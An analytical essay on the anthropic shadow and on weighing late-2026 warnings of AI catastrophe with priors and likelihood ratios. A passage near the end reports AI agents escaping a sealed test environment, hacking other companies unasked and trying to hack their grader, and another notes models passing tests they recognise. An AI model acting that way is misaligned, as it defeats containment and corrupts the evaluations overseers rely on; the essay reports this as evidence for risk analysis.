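Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Take 200 planets like ours through one period. On 100 of them nothing erupts, and humanity survives. The other 100 have an eruption, and humanity survives on only 10. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, 10 of which have had an eruption. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 1 period out of 11, although the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher.

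If *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, then:

P(eruption | survival) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

True chance / chance among survivors = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q* = 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If nobody could survive an eruption, anyone alive would find a history without eruptions, whatever the true rate. Ćirković concluded that the possibility of such events "completely destroys our confidence in predicting from past occurrences". If the same reasoning applied to warnings, an unbroken run of failed extinction predictions would be worthless as evidence.

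### Long survival as evidence of low risk

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 applies to people who already know the true rate of eruptions and want to work out what they should expect to find in their past. We have the reverse problem, because we know the past and want to estimate the rate.

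Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, has one person alive in each generation. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows the chance of surviving an eruption. He learns from the geological record that volcanoes erupted before a certain share of the generations and that no eruption was fatal. Thomas argues that Jack should take that share at face value as an estimate of *P*, just as he would with the share of heads in a long series of coin flips.

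The argument builds up to Jack's case through two simpler ones. In Barking Dog, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time his dog sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she stays quiet throughout. Jacob has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, even though it suggests that there were few heads. If she stays quiet after each of *h* heads with probability *q*, the probability of silence is *q*ʰ, whether the coin is fair or biased. The count screens off the silence, just as reading a thermometer screens off a friend's report of the reading.

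In the second case, Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where volcanoes threaten nobody. A fatal eruption on Earth would correspond to a bark, and Jill would have survived to notice it. She learns how many eruptions there were and that none was fatal, so she should reason as Jacob did and trust the count.

Unlike Jill, Jack could never have discovered a fatal eruption in his past. But he and Jill can know all the same facts about the Earth, including that Jack is alive. The only other relevant thing Jack can know is that he is Jack and not Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why he should learn anything about volcanoes from that. Only what Jack did observe matters, not what he could have observed in other circumstances.

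A calculation shows the problem with the factor of 5.5. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods and considers only two possible values of *P*, 1/2 and 1/11. The chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%.

| Evidence | Probability if *P* is 1/2 | Probability if *P* is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
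| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, we should expect a single eruption in 11 periods if *P* is 1/2, and someone who started at even odds and used only this row would give the higher rate a probability of 80%. But humanity would almost never survive 11 periods at that rate, and counting this too lowers the probability to about 1%. One head in 11 coin flips gives exactly the same ratio of 72, so no correction for survival is needed.

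Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is. Toby Crisford made much the same argument two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using the example of a planet where catastrophes can turn the sky green instead of killing anyone. People who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But they should trust their count, because the sky is also more likely to have stayed blue if the rate is low.

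Survivorship bias is still a real problem. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. So before dismissing a survivor's record, we have to ask whether the survival itself was informative.

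### How long humanity has lasted

The dispute matters for estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, began with the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate *μ* is constant, the probability of lasting *t* years is:

P(survival for *t* years) = e^(−*μt*)

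If the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would be about a million times less likely to have survived 200,000 years than if the risk were negligible. At 1 in 87,000, survival would be ten times less likely. The paper treats the first figure as a nearly certain upper limit on natural risk and the second as a likely one. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

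Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried that these limits were too low. A species may need a long time to develop the language and science needed to study its past, so any species able to do so would find a long one. They therefore recalculated the limits for a species that has already reached this stage. If reaching it depends on one chance step, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. The change is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so early. If extinction typically took 1,000 years, for example, typical observers would find only about 1,000 years of history behind them.

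In their analysis, the record is useless only if the stage takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas thinks they didn't need this defence. Their correction takes it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers, but lasting that long is itself unlikely at a high extinction rate. The whole of the evidence is that humans have survived until now and have become observers by now:

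P(survived and became observers | *μ*) = P(became observers by now | survived) × e^(−*μt*)

For natural dangers like asteroids, the first factor on the right doesn't depend on *μ*, so it cancels when we compare two extinction rates. The original limits therefore stand even if it takes exactly 200,000 years to become an observer.

The same reply applies to vacuum decay. When Thomas counts all 13.7 billion years without it, and not just how late Earth formed, the 5% standard rules out average survival times below 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion. The 2.5 billion figure was meant to avoid a false sense of security, but it left out some real evidence of safety.

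Someone who rejects Thomas's reasoning can still get a low natural extinction rate from evidence that depends less on human luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a high estimate of 1.8 mammal extinctions per million species per year, and 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well below their limit of 1 in 14,000 per year. Communities in South Africa apparently thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If our ancestors had repeatedly escaped extinction by luck, we would expect to find more traces of narrow escapes.

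### Where assumptions about observers matter

Thomas's weakest step is from Barking Dog to the Martians, because an eruption can change how many people ever exist and a coin flip usually doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn anything about the world from the mere fact that they exist. Under one of the two dominant rules, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. The other, the self-indication assumption, widens the pool to all observers who might exist, so your existence is evidence for worlds with many observers.

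The rules give very different answers to the doomsday argument. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) describes a civilisation that escapes its early dangers and might eventually contain a billion times as many people as one that doesn't. If you are a random member of your civilisation, you are far more likely to be born this early in a short-lived one, which suggests that the end is near. If you are instead picked from all possible observers, you are also more likely to be in a long-lived civilisation, and the two effects cancel.

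Thomas avoids both rules. His principle is that when you know the chance of an ordinary event, you should expect it with that probability. He thinks it would be absurd to revise your view of a coin because of how many people its result might bring into existence. But readers who prefer one of the standard rules can reject most of the anthropic shadow without accepting this principle.

Someone called Trammell showed why in a comment on the forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024). Suppose humanity is equally likely to face a 50% risk of extinction after one period or no risk at all. One person lives in each period, and nobody lives beyond the second. A person in the second period should lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 33% under either rule. We would make the same change after a dry day if we had thought it equally likely that the chance of rain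 was 50% or zero.

Lukas Finnveden replied in the same thread that the rules come apart if the universe contains several inhabited planets that all face the same level of risk. The table extends Trammell's example to show how much this matters. Each figure is the probability that a person in the second period should give to the dangerous hypothesis, having started at 50%:

| Rule | One planet | Two planets | A very large number |
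|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Self-sampling among all observers | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| Self-sampling among observers in the second period only | 33% | 43% | 50% |

Only the bottom right cell contains the full anthropic shadow, in which our survival doesn't change our estimate of the risk. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also found that the shadow requires both a great many inhabited planets and a rule that you are a random observer only among those who live at the same point in their planet's history. There may well be many inhabited planets, but it is hard to justify leaving out everyone who lived earlier, or to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens. Finnveden also concluded that there is no significant anthropic shadow.

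Some objections to Thomas were later withdrawn. Will Howard imagined a player who keeps drawing balls from a jar and loses at once if a ball is red. He argued that players who survive many rounds will always become too confident that red balls are rare, and should stick with their initial estimate. He withdrew the objection after he simulated the game and found that the ordinary Bayesian strategy did best. Some players do become overconfident in a dangerous jar, but players with safe jars survive far more often, and the two groups balance as Bayes' rule requires. A commenter had argued against Crisford that survivors should consider only what survivors would see, but withdrew that objection too.

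In the thread, Scott Alexander noted that most planets can't support life, and that we explain our luck in having one that can by saying that observers could not have found themselves anywhere else. He asked why the same explanation shouldn't work for our luck in avoiding catastrophes. Trammell answered that Earth's long record is poor evidence that other planets are hospitable but good evidence that Earth is. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) confirms the standard view that our existence is hardly any evidence of how common life is in the universe, and adds only that the chance of at least one observer somewhere must be moderate. Trammell's distinction limits what believers in the shadow can take from these results, because whether Earth is safe is a question about one planet whose history we can examine.

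Alexander still thought a weaker claim might be true, that the shadow could be real if one accepts assumptions about as strange as those behind similar puzzles. Trammell doubted even that, and guessed that any rule that produces the shadow would have stranger implications than either of the standard rules. So the shadow is logically possible, but nobody in the debate has offered a good reason to adopt the rule that produces it.

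### What survival implies about extinction warnings

Suppose people have given 100 independent warnings of human extinction, and any warning that was true would have ended with everyone dead. If each warning had a 1% chance of being true, the probability that humanity survived them all is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. If each had a 10% chance, that probability is about 0.003%. On Thomas's view, our survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14,000. But if we take survival as given, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the hundred failed warnings don't favour either rate.

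Hardly anyone would accept the consequences of taking survival as given. Laplace's rule starts from an estimate of 50%. If failed predictions of doom don't count as evidence, the estimate is still 50% after 200 of them, and the next street preacher who predicts a date for the end of the world has an even chance of being right.

Treating survival as uninformative also leads to bad decisions, as Crisford shows with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If survival were no evidence of which gun you hold, you would have no reason to keep it. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch must use the dangerous gun once and has about one chance in 1,000.

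The factor of 14,000 is nevertheless far too large for the real record, for reasons that have nothing to do with observers. Repeated warnings within one tradition are not independent, and people may avert a real danger, or it may kill fewer people than predicted. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens:

| Record of extinction warnings | Chance of survival if 1% are true | Chance of survival if 10% are true | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1% |
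|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent warnings, and every real danger is fatal | 37% | 0.003% | 14,000 |
| 100 independent warnings, and one real danger in ten is fatal | 90% | 37% | 2.5 |
| 10 independent warnings, and every real danger is fatal | 90% | 35% | 2.6 |

A defender of AI warnings therefore has a better argument than the anthropic shadow. Humanity's survival is good evidence that few past warnings described real dangers that were certain to kill everyone, but only modest evidence against many of them having described real dangers that people or luck kept in check.

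Even people who take our survival as given can learn from the record of disasters that stopped short of extinction. Suppose each real danger had a 20% chance of killing most of humanity but leaving some survivors, and an 80% chance of killing everyone. If a tenth of warnings were true, 89% of worlds that survived 100 warnings would have had at least one such near-extinction, compared with only 18% if a hundredth were true. No catastrophe on that scale has followed a warning in our history, which favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1 without counting our survival as evidence.

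### Predictions that would have left witnesses

The objection from survival doesn't apply to much of the record. The Millerites expected to be among the saved, and Dorothy Martin's followers expected to be aboard the flying saucers. If either prediction had come true, plenty of people would have been around to say so, so the failure of these predictions is ordinary evidence, like a failed rain forecast.

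The exceptions are prophecies that everyone will vanish at once. Even for these, the anthropic shadow may not help, as *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* partly concedes. It suggests that most people who predict that God will end the world probably mean that it must end in every possible version of history, not just in most of them. If so, the prophecy rules out survival by luck, and anyone alive the next morning has refuted it.

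We don't need to raise the base rates estimated from failed religious predictions to account for our survival. The case is even clearer for the technological predictions on Landau-Taylor's list, since bombing, famine and exhausted resources would have ruined civilisation but left many survivors to report it.

Even someone who believes in the shadow can also safely score warnings of mass death short of extinction. The size of the supposed bias depends on the chance that humanity as a whole survives the event. If the event is again as likely as not in each period, the formula gives the factor of 5.5 when that chance is 10%, but only 1.005 when it is 99%. A researcher worried about hidden extinctions could therefore study warnings of pandemics, famines and wars that might kill millions, because survivors and archives exist whether the warning was right or wrong. The researcher would still have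 to use biology or technology to judge how many dangers of that size could grow to threaten everyone.

### Old records and new technologies

A long period of safety limits a danger only if the danger was present throughout and has not grown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, climate change caused by humans and other modern risks from their bounds for this reason, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude most man-made disasters. Applying the standard behind the figure of 1 in 87,000, under which a risk is too high if it makes our survival ten times less likely, gives very different limits for newer dangers:

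| How long the danger has existed | Highest constant annual risk compatible with survival |
|---|---|
| 200,000 years (natural dangers) | 1 in 87,000 |
| 81 years (nuclear weapons since 1945) | 1 in 36 |
| 5 years | 37% |
| Not yet | No limit |

Narrowing these limits takes evidence beyond our survival. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the nearly certain upper limit for all natural dangers combined.

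Our past survival can sometimes limit the estimated risk of a new technology, if the same process already occurs in nature. Cosmic rays collide with matter all the time, and the safety report on the Brookhaven collider estimated that any dangerous collisions would happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature as in particle accelerators. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with their upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years and calculated an annual risk from accelerators of less than one in a trillion. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because training and releasing AI systems has no natural counterpart with a record of billions of years.

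Turchin and two anonymous co-authors argue that the anthropic shadow makes new actions especially dangerous. They compare the Earth to an overinflated balloon that only luck has kept from bursting. They think a catastrophe such as runaway warming may be long overdue, and that a small human disturbance could trigger it. In response to the self-indication argument, they say that every habitable planet may need some minimum of luck, so observers can't expect to find a planet without any.

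That may be true, but we would need evidence from geology or physics to know how much luck the Earth needed. Without it, survival counts heavily against the idea that a catastrophe is overdue. In the paper's toy example, a sterilising event has a half-life of 100 million years, so a planet has an even chance of escaping it for that long. The chance of escaping it for 4.5 billion years is then about 1 in 35 trillion. On Thomas's view, Earth's survival favours a half-life of a billion years over one of 100 million by more than a trillion to one.

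The part of the argument about new actions doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. A balloon that has hung undisturbed for a year probably won't burst by itself, but that record is little evidence of what a pin would do. Records of warnings have the same limit. Before 1945, as far as anyone knows, humans had no technology that could have killed everyone, so a warning that they were about to cause human extinction would almost certainly have been false. The failure of such warnings is weak evidence about later ones.

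## A worked estimate for AI risk claims

In late 2026, people warning about AI say that the danger is near, that delay will be harmful and that action is needed. These are three of the four apocalyptic features. The fourth, that only a few people give the warning, no longer applies. The three features justify cutting the odds that the danger is real by a third to a half, which would make its probability negligible only if it was already low.

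### The danger and the catastrophe

The claim to assess is that advanced AI poses a real danger of global catastrophe. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. The danger counts as real if the AI systems that companies are likely to build in the next few decades would have at least a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, assuming nobody takes more precautions than they do now. The 10% threshold is a choice, and a 1% threshold would call for a higher prior because the claim would be easier to satisfy.

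The probability that this claim is true differs from the probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger very seriously but thinks people can avoid most of the harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Both agree that the danger is real but disagree about how likely it is to cause harm.

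Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and a one in five chance that a real danger would end in catastrophe, given what people will do about it. The probability of catastrophe is then about 6%. Published forecasts mostly give the probability of catastrophe, so they need converting before they can serve as priors for the danger being real. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at 3%. If extinction is the only catastrophe counted and the one in five chance still applies, that implies a 15% chance that the danger is real.

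### Near dates and distant ones

The shortest dates come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Lockwood quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei said that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation without human help.

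These predictions give hedged ranges, whereas Miller's gave a single day, 22 October. The earliest is for an expensive cyberattack, which would fall well short of a global catastrophe, although Amodei expects the damage to grow from there. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies, gives no date. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress.

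Forecasters outside the AI companies give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders'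 warnings of imminent superintelligence.

A critic can fairly point out that the alarmed put the decisive moment much nearer than the panel does. But the panel forecast an ability rather than a disaster, and a dangerous system might not need to beat top professionals at everything. The survey also came before the summer, when Amodei says AI began to advance drastically faster. One of the panel's forecasts already looked slow. In April the median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

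Even 2050 is within a few decades, so it counts as imminent by the definition used for the other warnings. The gap between 2027 and 2050 matters more for how much we trust the speakers. If 2028 arrives and nothing is out of control, Coxon's forecast will look poor, but the danger could still be real, because the panel's dates allow much more time.

### What changed in 2026

Amodei writes in his September essay that "we must slow the pace", and the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* quotes him as sending a "message of urgency". The July letter is much calmer. It says the world may need the option to buy time, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes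 necessary".

Some of the comments beneath the letter sound far more like prophecy than the letter itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and compares the point at which AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But only 76 of the 1,171 signatories had left a comment, and other comments are mild. Coding the letter's urgency from its most alarming comment will therefore give a different answer from coding the text that everybody signed.

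Urgency counts more against a warning when it never ends and nothing prompts it. Amodei names two things that prompted his. One is the speed-up, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, whereas Miller never said that an earlier year had been too soon to worry.

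### Many signatures from a few employers

The letter's signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by 2 August. In September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call to slow down, though Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed more work. The group Cegłowski described as a few lone heroes now includes much of the industry's leadership.

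The signatures are less independent than their number suggests. In *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) tallied the first 1,134 and found 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, so four employers supplied 98% of them. The signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Colleagues read the same internal reports and often own shares in the same company. The formula for correlated prophecies applies here too, adjusted for the unequal sizes of the groups. If the correlation between colleagues' judgements is 0.1, the 1,134 signatures count as about 29 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they count as about six. The letter also doesn't show how many colleagues read it and decided not to sign.

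Their interests are hard to read. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown may suit whoever is ahead. But Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as calling this "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Even a large sacrifice would mainly show that Amodei believes the warning, just as the Millerites showed that they believed theirs by leaving their crops unharvested.

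Alarm has also spread beyond the companies. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on the pace of development. Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers have promoted Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a global slowdown. Neither is strong evidence, because lawmakers and YouTubers mostly learn about AI from the same experts.

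Informed outsiders are a better test, and they are divided. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone can expect that and still think AI might cause a catastrophe, but a group convinced by the warnings would be unlikely to answer this way.

### What the warnings ask for

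In November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh lists its five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block releases and even training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The law would also set capability levels that no model could exceed without matching gains in safety.

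This is a call to act, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The outside evaluators are the most informative part of the proposal. They could report that the models are safer than Amodei fears, much as Szilard's experiments could have shown a chain reaction to be impossible. That possibility counts in the warning's favour, but only slightly, because a model that recognises a test may pass it whether or not it is safe. If governments pass such a law and no catastrophe follows, people may argue, as they did about Y2K, over whether the precautions worked or the danger was never real.

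| Feature | AI warnings in late 2026 | Does it fit the apocalyptic pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Months or a few years in the starkest warnings, no date in the July letter | Mostly |
| Urgency | Slow down now, or at least prepare to | Yes, though it follows specific events |
| Few people alarmed | Over 1,100 company employees and several company heads | No |
| Call to act | Outside testing, waiting periods and power to block training | Yes, with some checks on the warning itself |

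The language fits the apocalyptic pattern even better than the features do. Team Human says AI could be the best thing that ever happens to humanity, or the last. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance, if people handle it carefully. Briggs's imaginary prophet offered much the same choice between heaven on earth and ruin.

### Transformation without a sudden takeover

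In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation. They criticise the belief, held by AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor et al. still take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to repeat the tests with better models.

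Their criticism is about mechanisms, so it shouldn't change the likelihood ratio for resemblance. If organisations and physical processes slow a dangerous system down, people have more time to notice and respond. That lowers the chance that a real danger leads to catastrophe, and it may also lower the chance that the danger is real. Someone who had given the danger a 30% chance of being real, and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it was, might keep the 30% and cut the 20% to 10%. The probability of catastrophe would then fall from 6% to 3%.

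Kapoor and his co-authors also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A critic might cite them against people who warn of catastrophe, but they too are asking for prompt institutional reform.

### From the features to a combined ratio

The plausible ratios ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 for imminence, 0.7 to 1.1 for urgency and 0.8 to 1.1 for calls to act. Because these features usually occur together, all three provide little more evidence than the strongest one alone. A combined ratio of 2/3 is a reasonable middle estimate. Using the lowest plausible figure for imminence, with no further adjustment for the other two, gives a ratio of 1/2.

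Multiplying the three lowest figures, as if the features were independent, gives 0.28. A ratio of 1/10 is therefore lower than these ranges allow, but worth including for critics who think the ranges are too favorable to the warnings.

The missing fourth feature, support from informed outsiders, could raise the odds that the warning is true. Among warnings that are decades old, an estimated 60–90% of true ones and 10–30% of false alarms have gained many informed supporters, which would multiply the odds by between 2 and 9. Those figures are for outsiders with no prior commitment, and AI company employees hardly qualify, so the estimate below leaves the signatures out. Counting them at 2, the low end of that range, would raise the combined ratio from 2/3 to 4/3, and the whole profile would then slightly favour the warning.

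### Four starting points

The priors in the table reflect different views about which past warnings to compare AI warnings with. Under the mixture method, someone who is 99% sure that AI warnings come from a prophecy-like process would have a prior of about 1%. A prior of 5% is close to the estimate from the environmental alarms that Green and Armstrong collected. The 20% prior comes from the three clearest failures among Landau-Taylor's technological dooms, and the 58% prior is the share of Mazur's health warnings that were valid. None of these priors needs to be raised to account for our own survival.

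| Prior probability that the danger is real | After a ratio of 2/3 | After 1/2 | After 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 58% | 48% | 41% | 12% |

For example, 20% corresponds to odds of 1/4. Halving them gives 1/8, or 11%, and dividing them by ten gives 1/40, or 2.4%.

The prior affects the answer more than the likelihood ratio does. Raising the prior from 1% to 58% multiplies the odds by 137, while moving from the harshest ratio to the mildest multiplies them by less than 7. Two people who start from those priors and agree that resemblance halves the odds would still end up at 0.5% and 41%. They would do better to discuss whether AI warnings have more in common with Miller's or with Mazur's than to argue about how apocalyptic a particular essay sounds.

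The 58% prior is the hardest of the four to defend, because most of Mazur's hazards could never have threatened the world. The 1% prior errs in the other direction by treating warnings from people who build and test AI systems as almost certainly the product of a process like Miller's.

### What it would take to dismiss the warning

Many critics want resemblance to do more than halve the odds. They want it to justify setting the warning aside. The ratio this requires is the odds at which they would stop worrying, divided by the prior odds:

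| Prior probability | Ratio needed to get below 5% | Ratio needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Just under 1 | 1/5 |
| 20% | 1/5 | 1/25 |
| 58% | 1/26 | 1/137 |

To bring 58% below 5%, the features would need a combined likelihood ratio below about 1/26. Even if every false alarm had all of them, fewer than one in 26 true warnings could have them all. Nothing in the record of hazard warnings supports that. Szilard's letter and the early warnings about COVID-19 described imminent threats, were urgent and made many requests. Mazur's sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of hype, but a 26-to-1 effect would have been hard to miss.

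Two calculations give a ratio near 1/26, but neither fits AI. The first multiplies the three lowest figures by 0.1, the lowest figure for a group that still has few informed supporters after decades. The product is 0.028, or about 1/36, but this treats the features as independent and requires a shortage of informed supporters that AI warnings no longer have. The second uses the illustrative ratio of 1/20 for a precise date with no physical basis, which would lower 58% to about 6.5%, still slightly above the target. A preacher who announces that AI will destroy the world on 3 May 2028 deserves that discount, but a researcher who says things could be out of control within about 15 months does not, at least not yet.

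A critic can still justify a low probability by defending a low prior. With a ratio of 1/2, any prior below 9.5% gives a posterior below 5%. The case for such a prior has to come from the record of comparable warnings or from what we know about AI, because the ratio already accounts for the resemblance.

### Adding evidence about the AI systems

What AI systems have actually done belongs in the calculation as a separate factor:

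**posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for resemblance × ratio for direct evidence**

The incident that alarmed Amodei is a good example. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got online and hacked two or more other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei adds that nobody had asked the agents to attack these companies, and that they also tried to hack the system grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with similar motives could have been catastrophic.

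The ratio for such an incident is the probability that it would have happened by now if advanced AI posed a real danger of global catastrophe, divided by the probability if it didn't. Suppose these are 60% and 20%, for a ratio of 3. Someone who had gone from 20% to 11% because of the resemblance would then rise to 27%, and someone who had gone from 5% to 2.6% would rise to 7.3%. A critic might reply that agents built to solve hacking problems will sometimes hack the wrong thing whether or not advanced AI poses that danger, and that better containment would stop them. If both probabilities are 60%, the incident doesn't change either person's estimate. This disagreement is much more useful than one about tone because engineers can investigate it.

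Evidence of ability is weaker than evidence of misbehaviour. Axios also reports that an unreleased Anthropic model had learned to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and that AI was writing more than 80% of the company's code. We would expect both if AI were powerful and safe, so their likelihood ratios are probably closer to 1. They matter more for estimating how soon a danger could arrive.

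Choosing the ratios before the results come in would be better. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that shows how. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict the pace of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical test results. Similar questions about danger would reveal which findings each side considers important, and neither side could change its answer afterwards.

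Direct evidence also overlaps with the alarm it causes. The July letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the state lawmakers called such behaviour a warning shot. Once a reader has counted the incident, the alarm of people who cite it adds little further evidence.

### Common errors and their direction

Mistakes in this calculation don't all favour the critics. The examples start from a prior of 20% unless they give another:

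| Error | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ratios for features that always occur together | Too low | Three features at 2/3 each give 7%, when the package is worth 2/3 and gives 14% |
| Using the resemblance to choose the prior, then again as a ratio | Too low | A prior of 5%, chosen because the warnings sound like prophecies, falls again to 2.6% |
| Counting an incident and the alarm that rests on it as separate evidence | Too high | Ratios of 3 and 2 give 60%, when the incident alone gives 43% |
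| Treating the probability of the danger as the probability of the catastrophe | Too high | 11% instead of 2.2%, if one real danger in five does its harm |
| Ignoring a large harm because its probability is low | Too little precaution | A 2.4% chance treated as zero |

The last error is to dismiss a warning because its probability is low, even after a correct calculation. A prior of 20% and the harshest likelihood ratio give a 2.4% probability that the danger is real. If a real danger has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.5%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, so the expected toll is about four million deaths.

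Governments already plan for improbable disasters. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

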